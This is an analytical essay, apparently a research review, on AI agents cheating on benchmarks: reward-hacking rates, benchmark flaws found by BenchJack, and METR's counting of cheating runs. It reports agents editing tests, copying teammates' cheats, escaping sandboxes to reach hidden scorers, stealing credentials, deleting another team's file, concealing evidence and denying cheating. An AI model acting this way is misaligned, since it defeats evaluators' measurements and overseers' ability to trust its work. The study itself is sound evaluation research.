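| Read and edit the tests | 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 | The default for comparison |
| Read and edit the tests, one submission | 33% on average | 80% success |
| Read and edit the tests, several submissions | 38% on average | 83% success |

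(The percentages for cheating refer to the conflicting version.)

The near-zero rate with hidden tests shows that hiding the tests stops this kind of cheating from working, but not that it makes agents less willing to cheat. An agent that can't see the test can't know that it requires 3 instead of 2, so even an agent determined to cheat would nearly always fail. Most of the few that still passed seem to have written unusually flexible solutions that happened to satisfy the altered tests.

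Read-only access to the tests helps most against models that cheat by changing them. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated successfully on the conflicting repairs, they changed the tests more than 79% of the time, so read-only access removed their main method. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote programs that treated the tested cases specially or manipulated the comparisons in the tests, which read-only access doesn't prevent.

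Allowing several submissions raised cheating by five percentage points and honest success by three. Zhong and colleagues suggest agents may turn to cheating after honest attempts fail. But extra submissions also give an agent more chances to get a faulty cheat working. The overall rates don't distinguish between these explanations. The effect is small compared with the difference between hidden and editable tests.

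### Instructions, exits and difficulty

Instructions also strongly affected cheating rates, though the effect varied with the task. On the conflicting programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest. Both prompts prohibited modifying the tests, but the strictest also instructed GPT-5 to stop if it found a faulty test and not to tailor its code to pass the tests. On the more complex software repairs, the strictest prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%.

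Letting agents end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help worked better on those repairs. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. In most benchmarks, an agent that reports a broken task fails it, as does one that gives up, so some of the cheating there may come from having no acceptable alternative, and not only from access to the scorer.

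In *ImpossibleBench*, agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard tasks, perhaps because cheating on a complicated software project also requires understanding its code well. This is some evidence against difficulty as the explanation for the high rate of cheating METR found on RE-Bench. However, every *ImpossibleBench* task is impossible to solve honestly, so the experiment can't show whether agents cheat more when an honest solution exists but is hard to find.

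For the same reason, these rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* is closer to ordinary use because it gives agents multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a check or inferring the answer from nearby information. Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

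### Learning from another agent's cheat

An agent can also learn about a scorer from other agents' submissions. Vaid studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026). The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

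Vaid also tested whether the verdict mattered by changing only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", and most copied one labelled "rejected", so the example had a large effect even when it was labelled as a failure.

In another experiment, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. That may be too pessimistic for this experiment, since about the same share cheated in the first round, when agents had no example to copy. If the baselines were similar, the reviewer's rejection cancelled most of the example's effect.

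In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When a benchmark runs many agents on the same task, they can therefore learn about the scorer from shared notes, even if the scorer returns very little information.

### A scorer inside the agent's workspace

Machine-learning tasks often come with one script that trains a model and another that evaluates it. If the agent can edit both, it can raise its score by improving the model or by changing the evaluation. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents changed the evaluation and which protections stopped them.

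The experiments used three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. One protection was to calculate the official score with a clean copy of the evaluation code, which the agent could not change. Another was to block access to the test data during training. The first runs used scripted attacks that tried to alter the evaluation and use the test data. Later runs used ordinary agents, whose prompt asked them to improve the score but didn't suggest either method.

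| Protection | Scripted attack on the evaluation | Scripted use of test data | Runs by ordinary agents with a compromised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% succeeded | 100% succeeded | 50% |
| Clean evaluation code | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each protection stopped one scripted attack but not the other, so a benchmark that protects only its scoring code is still vulnerable to an agent that trains on the test data. The ordinary agents never opened the test data during training. This is only partly reassuring, because in Chen, Lau and colleagues' study, stronger models often used readable labels when a simulated user pressed them for higher scores.

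The 50% rate is hard to interpret because it may depend mainly on the choice of agent designs. Atinafu and Cohen ran two designs equally often, and the rate was 50% with each of the two language models they tested. One design may have edited the evaluation script almost every time and the other almost never. One of the models, TinyLlama, is also very small, and some of its edits may have been clumsy rather than deliberate. But the edits were not all harmless, since the reported scores were often well above the true ones.

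The result was zero with clean evaluation code because an agent's edits could no longer affect the official score. This protection works whether or not the agent tries to cheat. It increased the median running time by about 25% to 31% for the ordinary agents, but combining it with blocked test data added only about 2% in control runs that changed no files.

### Weaknesses in popular benchmarks

Many benchmarks lack protections of this kind. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to search a benchmark for ways to get a high score without doing the tasks. It must run each benchmark in the official way and can use only the information and actions available to a model being tested.

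Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, which the AI Security Institute used in its feedback experiment. BenchJack found a working exploit for every benchmark, and on nine it achieved a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit covered less than 90% of the tasks. BenchJack reported 219 flaws, which Wang and colleagues sorted into eight kinds. The last column shows how many benchmarks had each kind as a major flaw, and some benchmarks had more than one.

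| Kind of flaw | What is wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the scorer share an environment | 4 |
| Reachable answers | The agent can obtain the reference solution | 2 |
| Execution of untrusted material | The scorer runs something that the agent controls | 2 |
| Unprotected AI judge | Text in a submission can influence the model that grades it | 0 |
| Weak text matching | A wrong answer can contain the text that the scorer looks for | 1 |
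| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer checks something easier than the actual task | 1 |
| Trust in unreliable output | The scorer relies on results that the agent may have altered | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires | 0 |

BenchJack measures what an agent could achieve if it set out to cheat, so a near-perfect score from an exploit doesn't mean that published scores are false. But models do sometimes exploit such flaws. IQuest-Coder-V1's developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but according to Wang and colleagues, the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' histories.

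The MLE-bench result is the most relevant to feedback access because agents never see their test scores on that benchmark. BenchJack still found answers that agents could reach and gaps in the scoring logic. Limiting what the scorer reports does not limit what the agent can reach or change. An agent that already knows about a flaw, perhaps from the benchmark's published code, can exploit it on its first submission without any feedback.

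Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the flaws. The repairs stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable because their problems came from how the agent and scorer were connected, not from isolated bugs.

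On the four benchmarks with sounder designs, three rounds of search and repair reduced the share of hackable tasks to below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means that BenchJack found no more exploits, but a stronger agent might find some.

### Cheating when the scorer is hidden

An agent without access to the scorer can still cheat by finding the answers. NIST, the US standards agency, gives examples in its account of cheating on agent evaluations. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Agents working on SWE-bench Verified had also found information about later versions of the software in the project's history.

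Whether such behaviour counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the definition. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the agent broke a rule or should have known better, because the score then doesn't measure what the evaluator wanted it to measure. This is a sensible rule for interpreting a benchmark, but a count based on it can't show how often agents knowingly disobey, since an agent with a search tool might reasonably think it is allowed to look things up.

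NIST also points out that loopholes make comparisons unfair. Suppose two agents can each solve 60 of 100 tasks as intended, and 20 of the other 40 have a loophole. An agent that uses every loophole scores 80 and looks more capable than one that keeps to the intended task, which scores 60.

Held-out tests can expose some of this cheating, but they may add little to what a language model judge already catches. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming tasks on which they could easily hard-code answers or edit the tests, and compared ways of detecting this. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection only minimally. Judges do worse on complex work. In Zhong and colleagues' study, they caught 86% to 89% of cheats on the programming problems but only 42% to 65% on the software repairs, where agents sometimes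 gave plausible excuses for code that contradicted the task.

Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable alternative. When the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### Agents that search for the scorer

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to learn about a scorer they couldn't see. According to OpenAI, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and for the test the company had made both less likely to refuse hacking requests.

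A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), describes the break-in as an attempt to find the evaluation's answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than stealing answer keys.

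Another part of the incident fits METR's view. According to an OpenAI statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

If METR is right about the motive, hiding a scorer can give capable agents a reason to look for it. But the evidence is limited to one incident, in a test that called for hacking and used models with weakened refusals. METR also had to infer the agents' motives from what they wrote and did. Nobody ran the same test with a visible scorer, so it isn't clear whether the agents would have stayed in their environment if they had known how OpenAI would grade them. They might have used the information to cheat there instead.

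Training may contribute to this behaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Anthropic, August 2026), researchers deliberately produced a model that learned to reward-hack during training. In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other systems to get an answer key. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or achieve a high score. The researchers consider their set-up a plausible picture of what could happen without their usual efforts to prevent and detect reward hacking. The study therefore shows one way this behaviour could arise, but not how common it is in released models.

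### Lower cheating rates in the newest models

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The outlets' figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

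Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test, which runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

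The table gives results for eight of the models, including those for Grok 4.7 and the two Claude models from InternetUA.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap between them and the worst models is far too large to be due to chance, but the order among the best is less certain because they cheated so rarely.

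These results can't be compared directly with METR's 30% for o3, because the tasks and the definition of cheating are different. For instance, the shared-storage scenario involves harming another team rather than deceiving a scorer. Gray Swan also didn't report how the rates change depending on whether an agent can see the scorer. However, models behaved very differently in the same scenarios, which shows that access alone doesn't determine how much an agent cheats.

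Some of the improvement may also depend on whether a model infers that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude models on a task with a planted shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, compared with 57% for Fable 5.1. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's rate to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only to 53%.

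The experiment took only a couple of days, and its author calls the findings very tentative, but they fit a second observation. On an unfinished benchmark from the author's group, Goodhart Labs, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two models had the same rate in Gray Swan's test. The apparent difference between two models can evidently depend heavily on which scenarios researchers choose.

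peralice also tried Fable 5.2 on a programming task from TerminalBench 4.0 whose scorer had known flaws that nobody had planted as a trap. The task rewards speed, and the target in this test was too high to reach easily by honest means. Fable 5.2 cheated by moving work outside the part of the program that the scorer timed and by tailoring its solution to the evaluation data. From results like this, the post tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the main improvement is on tests that the model can recognise as traps.

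## How should cheating runs be counted?

When an agent cheats on a task, the evaluator can count the run as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out. The choice usually makes little difference if cheating is rare. In June 2026, however, METR's estimate of one model's 50% time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating runs were counted.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

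METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release on the same suite of software tasks it used for other models. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with its basic scaffold. Its count includes strategies that a task disallows as well as exploits of bugs in the test environment.

On one task, Sol's mid-run submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The first method presumably works only where an agent can submit work and get feedback before the run ends.

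METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the first figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The two figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time that METR estimated in January for models since 2023.

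METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, because the result depended heavily on which runs METR identified as cheating and how it treated them. Excluding those runs left no data on several informative long tasks. The highest figure is also far above the suite's 16-hour limit for reliable estimates.

METR instead relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research work. METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. This judgement is reasonable, but it is less independent than a measurement because OpenAI supplied the scores. OpenAI also had to approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

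### Ten runs under three rules

Suppose an agent makes ten runs. It succeeds honestly in five, cheats in three and fails in two. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 5/10, or 50%. Leaving them out gives 5/7, or 71%, and counting them as successes gives 8/10, or 80%.

If the aim is to find out how often the agent could do the work honestly, each rule amounts to a guess about the three cheating runs. Let q be the chance that the agent would have succeeded in one of them without cheating. Its expected success rate would then be

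(5 + 3q) / 10

Counting the three cheating runs as failures assumes the agent would have failed all of them without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded in all of them. Leaving them out assumes it would have succeeded at the same rate as in the other seven runs, 5/7. The ten runs contain no direct evidence of how the agent would have done in those three without cheating, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, even ignoring sampling error.

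### Why the horizon moves more than the success rate

That range is wide, but much smaller than the 24-fold range in Sol's horizon. The horizon can vary much more because METR reads it off a logistic curve, and cheating on long tasks changes the curve's slope.

In the next example, an agent makes ten runs at each of four task lengths. It cheats only on the longest tasks, where it has three honest successes, four cheats and three failures. The last column comes from fitting the logistic curve to each row, with all runs weighted equally.

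| Cheating runs counted | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | Overall success | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 65% | 5.9 hours |
| Left out | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 6 | 72% | 11.7 hours |
| As successes | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 75% | 75 hours |

The success rate rises by only ten percentage points from the top row to the bottom, while the horizon becomes almost 13 times as long. If the agent had instead cheated once at each task length, with the same honest successes, counting the cheats as successes would have raised the overall success rate by the same ten points, but the horizon only to about 10 hours.

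When the cheats on 16-hour tasks count as successes, the agent passes most of the longest tasks in the suite, so the curve reaches 50% at a task length beyond the data. The curve also becomes flatter. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.22 in the bottom row, compared with 0.52 in the top row, so it takes more than twice as many doublings for the curve to fall by the same amount. If the slope stayed at its top-row value, counting the cheats as successes would give a horizon of about 13 hours instead of 75.

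Giving all models one shared slope could make the horizon less sensitive to the counting rule, because it would limit how far a few long tasks can move the horizon. METR tried this in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and the shared-slope version was the best at predicting results on task families left out of the fit. However, a shared slope can't show whether the agent could have done the long tasks honestly.

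Sol's cheating seems to have affected long tasks in much the same way. If excluding the cheating runs left no data on several long tasks, METR must have flagged every usable run on those tasks.

Failures on long tasks can lower the horizon just as much. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours. METR still estimated its horizon at 59 minutes, because the model failed every task between two and four hours long. Several cheating runs on long tasks have the same effect when METR counts them as failures, even if the model could have completed some of those tasks honestly.

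### What each rule measures

If cheating runs count as failures, the score measures how often the agent delivers the work the task requires. Someone who wants a faster program can't use one that only lowers the measured time. Cheats that reviewers catch also can't raise a model's score, so this rule is a sensible default for a public ranking.

Counting cheating runs as failures has the weakness of mixing ability with conduct. An agent that could solve a 16-hour problem but takes a shortcut gets the same result as one that has no idea how to solve it. In a safety assessment, this can be a dangerous error, because the evaluator wants to know what the model could do if someone got it to work properly, and a low time horizon may understate that.

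The failure rule can also understate how much usable work a model would do outside the benchmark, if it cheats less there. Ordinary work often has no scorer to exploit, so a model that cheats on a benchmark may have no similar opportunity. OpenAI had Sol respond to real coding tasks from its employees. According to Transformer, in about one task in 400, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. This category differs from METR's definition of cheating, so the rates aren't comparable.

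Excluding cheating runs avoids calling them successes or failures, but it assumes that the agent would have done about as well in them without cheating as it did in the rest. If an agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the ones that were going well, and the score is too high. If it cheats wherever a flaw is easy to find, it may cheat on tasks it could easily have done, and the score may be too low. In *ImpossibleBench*, the study of coding tasks with contradictory tests, agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks.

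This rule also discards data quickly. If the agent cheats on five of a task's six runs, only one run is left, and if it cheats on all six, the task drops out entirely. The remaining runs constrained the curve so little that the upper limit for Sol was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheats as successes measures what the agent can get the scorer to accept. This helps show how misleading a benchmark's scores could be, and breaking into a hidden test suite can take skill. But the time horizon is a poor measure of that skill, because task lengths are based on how long people take to do the work honestly. An agent that takes five minutes to find the answer to a 20-hour task in a readable file gets credit for 20 hours. Sol's 270-hour figure therefore doesn't show how long a task the model can do.

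If reviewers identify every cheat correctly, counting cheating runs as failures gives a lower limit on an agent's honest success rate on each task, and counting them as successes gives an upper limit, apart from sampling error. These rules don't strictly limit the agent's honest horizon, however. METR showed with Opus 4.6 that extra successes on very short tasks can lower a strong model's horizon, so counting cheats on those tasks as successes could also lower it.

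### Missed cheats and false alarms

Counting cheating runs as successes gives the same result whether or not anyone notices the cheating. The other two rules depend on reviewers finding it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs for its reviewers.

Misjudging one or two runs can change the horizon considerably. Under the failure rule, the agent in the forty-run example has a horizon of 5.9 hours. If reviewers miss one of its four cheats, that run counts as a success and the horizon rises to 8.2 hours. If they miss two, it rises to 12.7 hours. Wrongly flagging one of the three honest successes on the 16-hour tasks instead lowers the horizon from 5.9 to 4.6 hours.

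A real suite has more tasks, so misjudging one run would usually matter less. But mistakes may be concentrated in long, complicated tasks. Long runs leave more material to check, and complicated work makes it easier to disguise a shortcut or to mistake an unusual solution for cheating. Language model judges in *ImpossibleBench* missed far more cheats on software repairs than on the simpler programming problems.

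METR had access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before acting, which can reveal cheating that is hard to see in the finished work. METR also found that Sol's bad behaviour was fairly overt. METR worries more about a future model that appears to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Some incidents that OpenAI reported to METR already involved the model trying to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. If a model hides its cheating successfully, its horizon will rise under the standard rule and its published cheating rate will fall.

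### Running the tasks again

An evaluator can gather evidence about q by running the tasks again, but needs to change the conditions so that the agent works honestly on the occasions when it would otherwise have cheated, either by repairing the flaw or by making the rules clearer. Repeating each cheating run until the agent produces an honest one has the same problem as leaving the cheating runs out, because the extra data still come only from occasions when the agent chose not to cheat.

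Suppose the evaluator adds an explicit ban and repeats all ten runs in the first example. The agent now succeeds honestly in six, cheats in one and fails in three. Depending on the counting rule, the success rate is between 60% and 70%, compared with 50% to 80% before the ban. If the agent stops cheating, all three rules give the same success rate.

Clearer rules against cheating might help with Sol. Transformer reports that OpenAI attributed the model's misbehaviour partly to "interpreting user instructions too permissively", and METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task can influence how often models cheat. An explicit ban worked well in the study of pressure on coding agents described earlier. But OpenAI also blamed the model's overeagerness to complete the task, which a clearer rule may not fix, and strict instructions did much less to stop GPT-5 from cheating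 on software repairs in *ImpossibleBench*.

Changing the instructions makes results harder to compare across models. If METR tested Sol with an explicit ban on cheating and kept the old results for other models, part of any difference could come from the new wording. To rule that out, METR would have to rerun the other models too, and it says a full evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Repeating that for every model would take a lot of time, especially in the short period before a release.

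As well as clarifying the task, explicit rules may suggest to a model that someone is checking for cheats. In the informal test with a planted shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut much less often after learning that it was in a benchmark. Results under an explicit ban are therefore better evidence of what a model can do honestly than of how it will behave for a user who doesn't think to write one. The original runs are better evidence of that behavior, provided that their instructions resemble what users actually write.

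### When the rule changes the ranking

GPT-5.4, which METR added to its published results in April 2026, had already shown that the counting rule could change which model ranked higher. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that its time horizon was about 5.7 hours when reward hacks counted as failures and about 13 hours when they counted as successes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead only when reward hacks counted as successes.

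These figures may be unreliable because the article is AI-generated and relies on preliminary results that an observer shared. It also wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can operate on its own.

The reversal is also uncertain. Opus 4.6's 12 hours was scored under METR's standard rule, so putting GPT-5.4 ahead means counting its cheats as successes but any by Opus 4.6 as failures. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to both. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is also wide enough to include both of GPT-5.4's estimates, so neither order is well established.

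Counting cheating runs as successes multiplied GPT-5.4's time horizon by about 2.3 and Sol's by about 24. Sol probably cheated more often, but the limited length of the suite's tasks must also have contributed to the difference. Both of GPT-5.4's estimates fall at lengths where METR has tasks, and its failures on longer tasks still limit the estimate. Counting Sol's cheats as successes put its estimate at nine times the length of the longest possible task in the suite, where METR has no results to constrain it.

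## Do agents do worse on tasks without clear feedback?

Agents seem weaker relative to experts on tasks without quick feedback on whether their work is good. METR reported this in November 2026, in an update that also showed rapid progress on long software tasks. But tasks without clear feedback tend to differ in subject, in how people judge the results and in how much practice agents get during training, so the missing feedback may not be the main cause.

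### Tasks of up to 200 hours

METR's previous suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, which was too short to measure the strongest models. For the update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take a skilled person up to 200 hours, or five working weeks. They estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.9 months). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

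A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth in a year. The two ends of the interval correspond to about 52-fold and 5.5-fold growth. METR's January estimate for models since 2023 was 131 days, or 4.3 months, which is within the new interval, so the update doesn't establish that progress has sped up.

Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because timing people on such long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks*, a post on LessWrong, calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. With 200-hour tasks, the same plan would take 20,000 hours and cost more than $6 million at the same hourly rate, and each participant would have to spend five weeks on a single task.

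Estimates of how long a task takes can be off by a factor of four, the error margin METR gave in March, so a task listed at 200 hours could plausibly take anywhere from 50 to 800 hours. An error concentrated in the longest tasks would also distort the trend.

Suppose the leading horizon appears to grow from 4 hours to 40 in a year, doubling every 3.6 months. If the 4-hour tasks have accurate times but the tasks listed at 40 hours really take people 20, the true growth is fivefold and the doubling time is 5.2 months. Progress would still be fast, but forecasts would change considerably.

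### Tasks that only people can judge

The update also included open-ended tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them.

In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. A model can check whether the code for its evaluation runs, but it can't easily find out whether the evaluation measures something METR needs or whether the next generation of models will find a loophole in it. Researchers might learn these things only after using the evaluation for weeks.

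METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, but the designs have improved. METR rated the work of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it rated every model "clearly below the bar". Narrowly meeting that bar evidently doesn't make a design worth adopting.

In the other task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model can reread an argument and look for gaps, but it can't check its grade by running an experiment or looking up the answer. The only available standard is the judgement of people who know the subject.

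Kinniment and colleagues conclude that agents seem to have worse judgement than experts when they lack clear, fast feedback. A failing software test gives feedback that is both clear and fast, but other feedback can be slow or vague. A researcher may not learn for a year whether a research direction was fruitful, and a colleague may say immediately that a plan "feels thin" without explaining what to change.

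The philosophy task supports this conclusion more directly than the evaluation task does, because it compares models with people, while the evaluation designs were judged on whether they were usable. METR's researchers presumably reject many of their own ideas too, so the lack of usable designs is hard to interpret without knowing how often an expert would succeed with the same instructions and time. METR also has only a few tasks of this kind, so its choice of tasks could greatly affect the result.

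Faisal concludes that AI is improving far more slowly at work that nobody can easily verify. METR's results show that models perform worse on such work, but don't establish that they're improving more slowly. A rise from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year could be slow or fast, since verbal grades have no fixed distance between them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

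### MirrorCode: a specification the agent can check

METR also helped the research group Epoch AI develop *MirrorCode*, a benchmark where agents can check almost everything they do. Agents must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and bioinformatics tools.

The agent gets the original program, its documentation and example tests. The original runs from the command line, so the agent can give it and the copy the same input and compare the outputs. If the original prints a date as "03 May" and the copy prints "3 May", the comparison shows what to fix. The agent still has to work out a structure for the whole program by itself.

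To pass, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, and each target has hundreds or thousands of tests. If the agent could see them all, it could store the answers in a table instead of writing a working program. Epoch AI therefore hides an average of 34% of the tests from the agent.

Under these rules, the agent can easily find bugs that affect many tests but may miss those that affect only a few. Suppose a program has 1,000 tests and the evaluator hides a random 34% of them. A bug that affects ten tests will almost certainly show up in a visible one, since the chance that all ten are hidden is about 2 in 100,000. A bug that affects a single test has a 34% chance of being hidden. If a program has five such bugs and the agent fixes every one that the visible tests reveal, it has only a 13% chance (0.66⁵) of passing every test. The agent can improve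 its chances by inventing unusual inputs and comparing its program's output with the original's.

*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented preliminary results in April, before the full release, as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 solved one task in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch AI estimate that the same task would take a person two to 17 weeks. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% on the benchmark and could complete only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

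An exact specification doesn't make every large program manageable. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 56%. Every model failed the most complex tasks. In one run, a model worked on a single task for 19 days and used $2,600 of computing.

METR has observed that agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's time-horizon tasks. The week-long successes suggest the same, but we can't infer much about an agent's usual limit from a single solved task. Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same series, had an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours. If the logistic curve has a slope of β = 0.6, a model with that horizon would have a 16% chance of completing a two-week task and a 3% chance of completing a 17-week one. A benchmark of 25 programs could therefore include a few such successes even if the curve applied perfectly.

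The size of the advantage is also uncertain because of the human times. Seventeen weeks is 8.5 times as long as two weeks, or about three doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is about 11 months of progress.

### Feedback during the run or practice in training?

METR offered two possible explanations for the better results on MirrorCode. One is that its tasks give agents a precise specification to check their work against. The other is that AI companies already train their models on similar tasks.

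Agents may do worse on tasks without clear feedback because developers can give them far less practice on such tasks during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem many times, a scorer rates the attempts, and the behaviour in the successful ones becomes more likely. If 4 of 16 attempts at a coding problem pass the tests, training can reinforce what the model did in those four, and the developer can repeat this on thousands of problems. By contrast, deciding whether a research direction was well chosen can take months, and experts may still disagree at the end.

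Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives some support to this explanation. It found that progress had accelerated on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer. It found no clear acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark in which models have no external tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models arrived, so it could easily have missed a change.

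Both explanations involve easy verification, but at different times. Under the training explanation, the developer used a scorer months before the task, and the agent may no longer need one. Under the feedback explanation, the agent needs to check its work during the task. The explanations therefore predict different results when researchers change verification at only one of those times.

| Test | If feedback during the run matters most | If practice in training matters most |
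|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of task, with the means of checking removed | Success falls sharply | Success changes little |
| Unfamiliar kind of task, with fast and exact feedback | Agents do well | Agents do poorly |

In the AI Security Institute's experiment, verdicts from the scorer added only about three percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, which is limited evidence on the first test. The result fits the training explanation, but agents without verdicts could still test their own work.

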